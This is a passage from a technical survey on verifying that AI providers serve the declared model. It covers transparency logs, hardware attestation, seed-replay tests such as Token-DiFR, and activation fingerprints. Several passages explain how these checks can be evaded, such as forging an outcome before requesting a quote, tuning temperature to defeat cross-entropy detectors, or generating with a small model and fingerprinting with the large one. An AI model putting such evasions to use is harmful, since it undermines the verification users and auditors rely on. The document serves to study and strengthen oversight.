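where h₅₆₇₈ is the combined hash of the four new records. The operator sends h₅₆₇₈, and the client combines it with its saved R₄. If the result equals R₈, the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The client had to store only one short value.

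*RFC 9943*, an internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues for logs of signed statements, defines non-equivocation more strongly than Kao does. Its definition requires that everyone with access to the log sees the same ordered collection of statements.

Merkle proofs alone do not guarantee this, because a dishonest operator can run two versions of the log and give each client proofs from only one of them. *RFC 9162*, the IETF's Certificate Transparency standard, warns of this attack. Clients can catch it by comparing roots, since two different signed roots for the same log at the same size prove that the operator cheated. According to *Fortress* (2026), existing systems either publish the roots on a bulletin board that all users trust or have users exchange them directly.

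Chatbot conversations are harder to log in public than certificates, which anyone may read. In *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user and the server instead both sign a root covering all of the user's conversations, and the user's phone and laptop compare these roots to check whether the server has shown them different histories. This protects the user but gives a regulator no overall view. A public log can store hashes instead of text, as RFC 9943 allows. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) publishes encrypted receipts that only the AI agent's owner can read.

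A log operator can also leave receipts out of search results, as Figuera points out. If an owner asks for all receipts from one agent and the operator returns ten out of twenty, each of the ten still passes every check. The owner could download the whole log or submit receipts to several independent logs. The operator could also sign a statement that its list is complete, which would at least make it possible to prove later that the list was incomplete.

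### Records that nobody wrote

A log holds only what someone submits to it, so a gap in the records can have several causes. Suppose a monitoring system orders an AI agent to stop, and the log contains the system's record of sending the order but nothing from the agent. The order may never have arrived, the agent may have stopped without writing a record, or the record may have been lost. AIREP's checking program reports such evidence as missing, not as a failure, because, as Abak puts it, the lack of a receipt "does not prove non-delivery".

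*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of this. A company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes verification, and lists three approved emails. If the agent had also sent a fourth email without approval and never recorded it, the log would be the same. A check based only on this log must give the same result in both cases, so it can never soundly conclude that the claim is true. More signatures do not help, nor does a witness who signs only what the agent submits. The verifier needs a record from someone else, such as the mail server.

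In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on software that runs AI coding agents. They gave one such program a hash chain over its own records, then made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain verified all 28 times. In a separate test, comparing records with a ledger kept outside the program caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The ledger also showed that a popular program, which nobody had tampered with, had failed to save some of the model's replies in 19 of 28 runs.

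When a client uses a provider's API, the provider's log can expose runs that the client hides, and the client's receipts can expose runs that the provider drops from its log. This works only if the provider logs every request and somebody compares the log with the receipts. A provider that tests its own model is also the client, so no outsider has a record of the runs it leaves out.

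## Hardware attestation: binding a response to a measured machine

A provider controls both the key that signs its receipts and the software that uses the key. Hardware attestation moves the key into a chip, usually made by another company, so that a client can check whether the machine has loaded the software the provider promised to run.

### Measured boot

One such chip is the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. It contains measurement registers, which hold one hash each. The registers used during startup begin at a fixed value when the machine powers on, and software can change them only by "extending" them:

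$$R_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA256}(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here m is the hash of the component that will run next. In a measured boot, a small piece of permanent startup code hashes the firmware, extends a register with the hash, and then starts the firmware. The firmware does the same for the operating system, and the operating system does the same for the program that serves the model. Each component is measured before it runs, so it cannot prevent its own measurement.

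If the provider replaces the serving program with one that sends half the requests to a cheaper model, the register ends at a different value. The new program can extend the register again, but it would have to break SHA-256 to reach the expected value. Restarting the machine resets the register, but it also starts the measurements over.

To read the registers, the verifier sends the machine a nonce and asks for a quote, which is the nonce and the register values signed by the TPM with an attestation key that never leaves the chip. The chip's maker vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

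Newer server processors can do something similar for a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares its hardware with others. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the virtual machine's memory so the physical machine's operator cannot read it, and the processor signs a measurement of the software the virtual machine started with. Engineers call this kind of protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave.

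### Who checks the quote

A quote is only a signed list of hashes, so someone has to know which hashes are the right ones. RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, defines three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the hashes it expects, and with endorsements, in which the chip's maker vouches for the chip. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine. For the question about the plan, the provider's server would be the attester, an auditing firm could be the verifier, and the client would be the relying party. A client that knows the reference values can also act as the verifier.

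Sokolov (2026) argues in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the architecture's value lies in keeping these roles apart, because when a provider's software reports on itself, the evidence comes from the same system that is being checked.

If the serving program is open source, the verifier can read the code, build the program and hash the result to get a reference value. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that it produces exactly the same file every time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that otherwise, whoever builds the program can add something that is not in the published source. An old version with a known security hole still produces a valid quote, so the verifier has to remove its hash from the list of accepted hashes.

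### Binding a reply to the quote

So far the quote describes a machine and has no connection to any particular reply. A TPM quote has a field called qualifying data, which the requester fills in and the chip signs along with the registers. The nonce normally goes there. To bind a reply y, the server combines the reply's hash with the nonce n:

$$q = \text{SHA256}(\text{SHA256}(y) \,\|\, n), \qquad \text{quote} = \text{Sign}(R_0, R_1, \ldots, q)$$

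The verifier hashes the reply it received, adds its own nonce and checks whether the result equals the signed q. If the provider changed "No" to "Yes" after the quote, the two values differ. An old quote has the wrong nonce, and a quote from a machine that loaded different software has the wrong register values. Adding the hash of the prompt to q would also tie the quote to the prompt.

The TPM signs whatever q it receives without checking where it came from. Any program on the machine that can request quotes can therefore submit the hash of an invented reply and get a valid signature. The link between the hash and the model depends on the measured software. The registers have to cover every program that can request a quote, and the verifier has to know that those programs submit only hashes of real outputs. The registers also record only what the machine loaded, so the measurements stay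 the same if an attacker uses a bug to take over the serving program while it is running.

A server can use one quote for many replies by creating a signing key inside the enclave, putting the public key in the quote, and signing each reply with the private key. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a similar chat service, in which the enclave signs every response before it leaves. The drawback is that each reply then relies on an earlier measurement.

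### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov tested output binding on a single workstation, using swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM security chip. The experiment did not run a language model. A simulated boot extended four registers, and the last held a labeled digest in place of a hash of model weights. The output was the outcome field of an artificial signed action record. A small program checked the signature, the nonce and the registers.

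| Case | What Sokolov presented | What the check found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | A fresh quote from the expected setup | Valid signature, matching registers | Attested |
| Changed model measurement | A quote after a different digest went into the model's register | Valid signature, registers that differ from the reference | Contested |
| Replayed quote | The quote from the good state, in answer to a new nonce | Wrong nonce | Expired |
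| Forged outcome | A different outcome, with the quote from the good state | Qualifying data that doesn't match | Rejected |

Sokolov considers the changed model measurement the most important case. The action record still looks properly authorized, and only the hardware evidence shows that the machine was not in the state the operator claimed.

These results show that the protocol's logic works, but not that real hardware is secure. An emulator's key is stored in ordinary software, where the machine's owner can access it. The checking program did not examine the chip maker's endorsements, and Sokolov tested the "Expired" verdict only with a wrong nonce, not with a lapsed key or reference value. The forged outcome was also easy to detect because the forger reused a finished quote. An operator who forged the outcome first and then requested a new quote would have received a valid one. Sokolov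 names a real chip, a complete verifier and a properly measured model as the next step.

### Random sampling

Output binding works the same way whether the model picks its tokens greedily or at random, because the quote covers the finished output, not the steps that produced it. The verifier learns which machine state the output came with, and Sokolov calls this provenance. With random sampling, though, a third party usually can't reproduce the output by rerunning the model on the same input.

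Sokolov argues that to make re-derivation possible again, the machine would also have to measure the decoding settings and the random generator's state at the start of the reply, and that the rerun would still need the same numerical software and hardware.

A provider can thus attest outputs that it cannot reproduce, which is useful when runs vary with server load. But proving where an output came from does not prevent grinding, because every attempt on the attested machine gets a valid quote. Measured software can prevent grinding if it derives the seed from the client's nonce, as Sable does, and fixes the hidden prompt and settings. Repeated attempts then use the same random draws, and the verifier can confirm the rule by reading the server's code.

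### Whether the weights are measured

Launch measurements cover software, but the software usually loads the weights later, as data. A quote can therefore prove that a machine runs the right program without proving which model it serves.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines an early research design for keeping model weights and users' data secret. Anthropic developed the design alongside its report with Pattern Labs (now Irregular). A small program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine, where it decrypts the weights and prompts and passes them to the accelerator, the chip that runs the model. A TPM measures the loader's boot, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurement matches the expected value.

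The weights are not measured in this design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require a generic loader, so that the same program can serve many models, and they describe no hash of the weights in the evidence. The decryption keys give some indirect assurance, because a machine can decrypt only the models whose keys it received. But a company that holds the keys to a large and a small model could release either key. Most of the inference server also runs outside the loader, where engineers can change it often without endangering secrecy, but some of those changes could affect the answers.

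Anthropic's own key server is the verifier here, in RFC 9334's terms, although Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers. Anthropic has also publicly committed to building a prototype that would attribute outputs to a specific set of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI's summary of a meeting on verifying AI development.

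Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service, now in operation, that lets phones send private data to large Gemini models. The servers that receive and route requests run in AMD enclaves, and the models run on a hardened version of Google's own TPU chips. The phone checks only the first server and relies on each machine to check the next, up to the TPUs. Google publishes digests of the server programs in a ledger before the programs handle traffic. The description doesn't mention a digest of the model weights.

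The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that only Google and the auditors it admits can verify whether anyone has compromised a component. A central Google system checks the attestations and issues the tokens that let the servers trust each other, so Google is both attester and verifier. Anderson and colleagues conclude that users have strong protection against a rogue employee but not against a decision by Google as a whole. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

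According to the review, a separate server filters the model's response before it goes back to the phone, so the text the user sees may differ from what the model wrote. The reviewers also could not tell whether some programs depend on configuration files outside the ledger. If they do, a fault like the Kimi K2 template error could go undetected.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the programs for inspection and give researchers access to live machines, but does not mention measuring the weights.

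Apple's new machines use NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs, so the protected area includes the GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, encrypts its traffic with the processor and with other GPUs, and issues its own attestation report. In Hazy Research's design, the client checks that the processor's enclave is genuine, that the GPU is a real H100 in confidential mode, and that the virtual machine matches a published hash. All three checks would pass whichever weights the machine loaded, unless the virtual machine's image includes them.

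The software can fill this gap by hashing the weights itself. In one design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server inside the enclave computes a digest of the weights it has loaded and includes it in the attestation evidence. The verifier has checked the server's code, so it can trust the digest. The weights can stay secret, and an auditor's test scores for a model with that digest apply to the model in use.

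*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends attestation to individual replies. The enclave hashes the weights once at startup, then signs statements that cover the weights' digest, the inputs, the system prompt, the output and the verifier's nonce. Hashing once avoids rereading many gigabytes for each request, but the verifier has to trust the measured code not to change the weights in memory afterwards. Of the designs described here, this comes closest to proving y = F(W, x, r), though the proof still depends on trusting the hardware and the measured code.

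### What it costs

Confidential computing can have little effect on the speed of current GPUs, but only with the right software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same eight-GPU B200 machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured serving lost about 1–3% of its throughput, standard serving software lost 30–40%, and training lost 10–13%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they also report unfavorable results.

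Encrypted communication caused nearly all of the slowdown, while the GPU's arithmetic was barely affected. Each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. Recording the whole step in advance and sending it as one unit reduced the slowdown to 4%. Traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it slows the model most while it reads the prompt. With eight GPUs and a 1,024-token prompt, the performance loss was 14% for 256-token answers and about 1% for 2,048-token answers.

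The older H100 did worse than Blackwell in a test by engineers at Anonym, a Mozilla company. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found that throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 994 to 820 for one with 30 billion. These are drops of 15% and 17%, but the paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower number, which gives the extra capacity a provider needs. The wait for the first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, so untuned software may account for part of the difference from the Blackwell results.

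Neither benchmark includes the time for hashing the weights or producing quotes.

### Whom the client has to trust

Attestation lets a client check what is running without relying on the provider's word, but the client has to trust the hardware and the companies behind it.

The first party a client has to trust is the chip maker, because its keys certify every attestation key. Anyone who stole the maker's keys could vouch for machines that do not exist. The maker could also build a hidden channel into the chip, and Anderson and colleagues see no practical way to avoid trusting whoever makes the hardware that runs the model. With Google's TPUs, the maker is also the provider, so a client who distrusts Google gains little from the attestation.

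Flaws in firmware and drivers can let an attacker read protected memory or forge a signature. An attacker can also tamper with a component before it reaches the data center. Apple tries to limit this supply-chain risk by keeping an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple also roots its software attestation in at least two chips from independent vendors, so that one dishonest or hacked vendor is not enough to defeat it.

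Physical access is the most awkward problem. Researchers have broken the guarantees of confidential-computing hardware with physical attacks. Cloud customers usually buy this hardware to protect against a rogue technician or another tenant. In verifiable inference, the provider's own claim is in question, and the provider may own the building and have unlimited time alone with the machines.

The usual response is to make such attacks harder to carry out and easier to detect. Speakers at the FAR.AI meeting proposed enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them, along with tamper detection based on the physical properties of the chips. These measures may be enough to deter a provider that only wants to save on computing, but they are a weaker defense against a state that runs its own data center. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside such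 a data center are unlikely to suffice alone. Sensors that measure power use from outside could add evidence that does not depend on the chips' keys, although they give only a rough picture of what the machines are doing.

### Models that fill many machines

Most of these designs are easiest to picture with one machine, but the largest models do not fit on one. Asad and Grunseid put the usable memory of a B200 at 183 GB, or about 1.46 TB for a machine with eight. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each needs 2 TB, plus memory for users' conversations.

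Suppose machine A holds the first half of such a model and machine B the second half. A quote from B that covers the reply proves nothing about A, which could be running a cheaper model's layers. B's measured software therefore has to check A's quote, including the digest of A's half of the weights, before accepting any data from A. The client relies on B's code to do this check correctly, much as a phone does with Google's chain of servers.

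Confidential computing also slows inference that runs across several machines. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends and through slower encrypted channels. They did not measure the slowdown. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for running frontier models with several terabytes of weights.

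Chip makers are working on larger units. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 processors, extends confidential computing across the whole rack. Larger machines also produce more evidence to verify. Two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), list as open challenges how to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches as one trusted system, and how to bind them together so that an attacker cannot substitute a component or relay a genuine quote from a machine elsewhere. A verifier who accepts 72 valid GPU reports still needs proof that all 72 chips are in the same rack and worked on the same response.

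## Replaying an output with the same seed: Token-DiFR

Unlike a hardware attestation, which describes the machine that an output came from, a replay checks the output itself. The verifier needs the weights, the settings and the sampling seed, but cannot expect to get exactly the same text back because of rounding noise. Token-DiFR, the replay test by Karvonen and colleagues, therefore measures how far each of the provider's tokens scores below the token the verifier would have picked, and compares the result with what honest runs produce.

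### One pass over the finished reply

The verifier already has the whole reply, so it can feed the prompt and reply through the declared model together and get the logits for every position in one pass, instead of generating the reply token by token. Servers use the same kind of pass, called prefill, to read a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill's throughput at three to five times that of generation.

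At each position, the verifier rebuilds the Gumbel noise g from the seed, adds it to its own logits and finds the token v with the highest total. If the provider sent token c, the score for that position is

$$s = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

The score is zero if the provider sent the token that the verifier would have picked. Because the verifier feeds the provider's tokens into the model instead of its own, one mismatch does not invalidate the comparison of later tokens.

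In the earlier example of the plan, suppose the provider secretly runs a copy of the model with 4-bit weights, whose logits for "No" and "Yes" are 2.3 and 1.4 instead of 2.0 and 1.5. The noise is the same for both models.

| Token | Noise | Declared model: logit | Declared model: total | 4-bit copy: logit | 4-bit copy: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Yes | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

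The provider's copy picks "No". The verifier would have picked "Yes", which totals 2.1 against 1.8 for "No", so the score is 0.3.

The score reflects how far the logits have moved. The declared model puts "No" 0.5 ahead of "Yes", and the 4-bit copy puts it 0.9 ahead. Leaving "Maybe" aside, the two models pick different tokens only when the noise favors "Yes" by 0.5 to 0.9. This happens for about 9% of seeds, and the score is at most 0.4. Rounding noise usually moves the logits much less, so it causes fewer and smaller mismatches.

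With inverse-probability sampling, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking how easily a little noise could have moved the draw to the claimed token. In the earlier example, a draw of 0.80 selected "Yes", whose interval starts at 0.574. If the provider had claimed "No", the draw would be 0.226 away from that token's interval, much too far for rounding error to explain.

### From token scores to a verdict

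A single score of 0.3 is weak evidence, because an honest provider with a different chip will occasionally pick the other of two nearly tied tokens. The verifier averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens, which can come from many replies. A fault that affects every reply, such as a coarser number format, raises this average.

A score is infinite when the verifier's top-k or top-p cutoff excludes the token that the provider sent, because that token then has no total to compare. This happens even with honest providers when a token is right at the cutoff. It happened to about 4 tokens in 10,000 for an honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and to about 92 in 10,000 for a 4-bit copy. One infinite score would make the average infinite, so the verifier clips the scores, replacing any above a cap with the cap.

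The verifier usually sets the cap at a high percentile of the honest scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that a well-chosen cap could cut the number of tokens needed more than fivefold. A cap at the 99.9th percentile worked well for detecting quantization, which shifts many tokens a little. The 99.999th percentile worked better for rare bugs, because the evidence for them is a few very large scores.

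To set the alarm threshold, the verifier runs the declared model on trusted hardware and scores those runs in the same way. It can then choose a threshold that, say, only 1% of honest batches exceed. But somebody has to decide which runs count as honest. If the verifier accepts several kinds of chip and several serving programs, honest scores vary more, the threshold rises, and a cheating provider can deviate further without setting off the alarm.

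Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method for everyday use. The verifier deliberately disturbs one reference setup and accepts any setup that is no noisier than the disturbed one. For example, it could store the reference's KV cache, the model's saved intermediate results for the text so far, in 8 bits. A provider that uses an 8-bit KV cache to save memory would then pass.

### What the experiments found

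Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that divides its work among experts. They ran each model in nine configurations:

- The reference used vLLM in 16-bit format on one NVIDIA H200 GPU, with temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 50 and a fixed seed.
- Four honest variants changed only the chip (the older A100), the number of chips or the serving program.
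- Four faulty ones had 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed.

Each configuration answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens, which gave between about 400,000 and 800,000 tokens.

The provider and verifier usually picked the same token. Karvonen and colleagues report an overall match rate of over 98%, and their detailed figures show 99% for honest runs of the two smaller models. Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B matched 97–98% of the time on other hardware and 95% of the time with Hugging Face's software. The 4-bit copies matched 92–93% of the time. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is nearly certain regardless of the noise. The method therefore needs many tokens, since most of them give no information about the provider.

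The study measures detection by AUC, the probability that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A stricter version considers only thresholds that at most 1% of honest batches would exceed. The strict results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, were as follows when the honest pool included both chip types:

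| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The study's main result is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens with a standard AUC above 0.999. A verifier that can tolerate few false alarms would want closer to 1,000 tokens, which is still only a page or two of text.

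Token-DiFR missed the temperature change completely. Honest runs of this model on an A100 had an average score of 0.02, the same as runs with an 8-bit KV cache on an H200. Runs at temperature 1.1 on an H200 averaged less than 0.005, so they looked more honest than the honest A100 runs. Their scores were low because raising the temperature by 0.1 changes the noise by only a tenth, which rarely changes the winning token, and the margin is small when it does.

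The simplest remedy is to match the hardware. When the verifier used the same type and number of GPUs and the same serving program as the provider, Token-DiFR found every fault in all three models within a few thousand tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, mixed hardware made almost no difference.

Hugging Face's honest scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B were at least as large as those from an 8-bit KV cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left its software out of the main honest pool and reported it separately. They argue that the user has to decide whether such a difference is acceptable noise or a deviation worth flagging. A verifier's threshold therefore depends partly on the user's judgment.

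Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampling bug in which, for 1% of tokens, the sampler chose at random among the 2 or 32 most likely tokens, regardless of their logits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, the averaged score did not detect the version with 2 candidates. Counting only the scores beyond the 99.99th percentile detected it perfectly at 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend computing several such statistics from the same replay, since this takes almost no extra computation.

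### What the seed adds

Cross-entropy is an older way to score text, and it doesn't use the seed. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the verifier's model assigns to each token, so unlikely tokens raise it.

In the example, the declared model gives "No" a probability of 57% and "Yes" 35%, so the cross-entropy is 0.56 for "No" and 1.06 for "Yes". The provider's wrong token, "No", therefore gets the better score, and only the seed shows that the declared model would have sampled "Yes".

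Over many tokens, a 4-bit model raises the average cross-entropy, from 0.50 to 0.56 on Llama 3.1 8B, because it sometimes picks tokens to which the full model gives low probability. But a provider can cancel this increase by lowering the temperature, which makes its model choose likely tokens more often. Karvonen and colleagues matched the 4-bit model's cross-entropy to the honest model's by setting its temperature to 0.89, and cross-entropy detectors fell to near chance. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model. The average Token-DiFR score rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05, because the provider now had the wrong temperature as well as the wrong weights.

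Cross-entropy is still useful when a provider doesn't let clients set the seed, though it needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization. It also detected the temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B that Token-DiFR missed, since a higher temperature directly produces less likely tokens. However, its average depends on the subject. For example, a correctly generated list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones.

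Replaying an output with a known seed can also expose data hidden in it, because a token chosen to carry data is unlikely to match the one sampled with that seed. Rinberg and colleagues propose using replay this way to detect stolen model weights hidden in outputs.

At temperature 0 there is no noise, so the verifier only checks whether each token had the highest logit. Anyone with the public weights can do this without the provider's cooperation. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B and scored about 500,000 tokens per company. Groq's scores fell between those of the 16-bit reference and a copy with an 8-bit KV cache, which fits its advertised configuration. Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit model, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an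 older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A verifier can therefore tell from a high score that something in the execution identity differs, but not what differs or whether it makes the answers worse.

A dishonest provider can defeat these spot checks by serving the full model only at temperature 0. Checking ordinary traffic requires a known seed. In the ICML 2026 version, Karvonen and colleagues emphasize that a synchronized seed lets a verifier check any logged request later, even if the provider didn't know at the time that anyone would check.

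Token-DiFR tests a batch of outputs rather than a single short reply. An honest provider that had errors for one minute in a day would probably pass.

### Tests that need only the replies

Black-box tests examine only a service's outputs. They don't need a seed or the provider's help, so a client can use them on services that expose nothing else.

Some of these tests compare distributions. Karvonen and colleagues describe one, Model Equality Testing, which collects replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how often the replies agree position by position and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The rank-based uniformity test takes one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy, then ranks the service's reply among the local ones by likelihood. If the models are the same, the ranks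 spread evenly from lowest to highest.

Both tests can expose a crude substitution, but the rank-based test could not reliably tell an 8-bit model from the original. Token-DiFR does so within a few thousand tokens. A test that checks only the distribution also lets a dishonest provider choose among many acceptable replies to any prompt, and fixing the seed rules out almost all of them. Karvonen and colleagues showed this weakness only for cross-entropy, but a provider could tune its output to pass other distribution tests in the same way.

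Fingerprint tests, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on shadow APIs, try to identify which known model a service is running. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes these black-box fingerprints from white-box ones, which use the model's weights or its activations (the values it computes internally). It also distinguishes fingerprints, which come from traits the model already has, from watermarks, which somebody adds on purpose.

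Methods from 2026 look for these traits in several ways. *AdaptPrint* adapts its fingerprinting to the service's responses. *AgentProv* probes how a model uses tools. *API-TAIL* compares the tails of the likelihood distribution after aligning the temperatures, which should make the temperature trick harder to use. Both *AgentProv* and *API-TAIL* cite work on the risk that inference services will fake a fingerprint.

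Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the model that answered a set of test questions. It cannot show that the same model wrote a particular earlier reply, or that the provider used the agreed seed and settings. Fingerprinting is most useful for closed models, where the client doesn't have the weights needed to replay an output.

### Activation fingerprints

If the 4-bit copy picks the same token as the declared model, Token-DiFR detects no difference at that position, even though the copy's internal values were different. An activation fingerprint is a compressed record of those values. The provider sends it with the output so that the values can be compared directly during a replay.

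Sending the full values would take too much space. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, which at 16 bits each comes to 262 KB for every 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, by keeping only the 128 largest activations in the final layer, with their positions, and encoding them as a polynomial.

Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, uses a random projection instead. From a shared random seed, separate from the sampling seed, both sides generate the same matrix P, which has thousands of columns but only a few rows. The provider multiplies its activations a by this matrix and sends the short result. The verifier does the same with its own activations â and measures the distance:

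$$f = P a, \qquad \hat f = P \hat a, \qquad d = \lVert f - \hat f \rVert$$

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the two sets of activations are far apart, their projections usually are too.

Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999, where Token-DiFR needed 300. An 8-bit KV cache took about 16 tokens. The table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect the 8-bit KV cache with a strict AUC of 0.999:

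| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sides on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

The averages can be below one byte because the provider sends fingerprints for only some tokens. These figures come from classifiers that Karvonen and colleagues trained for both methods. TOPLOC itself uses a single threshold for all models, which they consider too coarse to detect small changes such as quantization.

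Activation fingerprints don't cover sampling. In the strict test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR scored about 0.51, practically chance, on both the wrong seed and the wrong temperature. The provider still computes the correct activations for the text it feeds in, and the method doesn't check how it chose that text.

Suppose a provider writes "Yes, the plan is safe" by hand, then runs the declared model over the prompt and this sentence and records the fingerprints. The verifier does the same and gets a perfect match. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say that fingerprints prove reconstructability, meaning that the model could have processed this text, but not that the model generated it.

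Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints still remove the main reason to cheat, because a provider has to run the correct model to get valid ones and so saves no compute. But their throughput figures suggest that a provider could save much of the compute and still have valid fingerprints. A small model could write the reply, and the large model could then read it in a single pass, which is three to five times faster than generating it. The provider would have to delay the fingerprints until the text was finished, which a client might notice if it expected them with each token. Token-DiFR would detect the substitution, because the small model's tokens would often differ from the ones the large model would produce with the same seed. For critical uses, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

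### Making honest runs identical

The thresholds are needed only because honest runs differ. If honest runs were identical to the last bit, a single mismatch would prove that the declared setup wasn't followed, and the verifier could check each reply separately.

Horace He's batch-invariant kernels make inference deterministic on fixed hardware, but reduce throughput by about 20%, by one estimate. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now include deterministic modes, but these are slow. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if one request in a batch needs determinism, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in its test.

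Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, traced much of this slowdown to the deterministic modes' use of one conservative kernel for each operation, whatever the batch. Many of the fast kernels are also repeatable, but the serving program chooses between them according to batch size, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Before the service starts, Detent fixes the values that determine this choice. With Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs, each output token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with ordinary settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes.

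The best values depend on the traffic, and Detent took up to 4.17 times as long with values tuned for a different kind of workload. A provider would therefore tune them to its own customers' traffic, and a verifier would need to know them, which makes them part of the execution identity.

Other systems fix the shape of the batch without changing the arithmetic. *BlockLock* (2026) added 5.4–6.9% to latency on two small models, whereas batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it. *CoRun* (2026) pads requests to fixed shapes. On three models, it produced the same tokens and probabilities for 32 seeded prompts whether each ran alone or all ran together, although each reply had at most eight tokens.

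Another option is to repair only the tokens that change. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that batching alone flips 0.3–1.3% of tokens at temperature 0. Flips happen when two tokens are nearly tied, so MarginGate rechecks only those steps. It made the text fully repeatable on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B by rechecking 15–19% of steps, but a reasoning model needed rechecks at 49.5% of steps. Even when the tokens are identical, the logits at unchecked steps may still differ in their last digits.

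The overhead of repeatable inference appears to be falling fast. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company's technical report on its model, describes kernels for training and serving that give repeatable results with "minimal performance overhead". Where a serving system needs two kernels, DeepSeek designed the second to add numbers in the same order as the first.

### Recording the batch instead

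Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, instead leaves the fast kernels unchanged and records what their results depend on. Running unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software, Cankaya got bit-identical results whenever the chip model, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. Results also matched exactly across different physical A100 cards rented from two cloud companies. The number of other requests in the batch affected the results, but their text never did.

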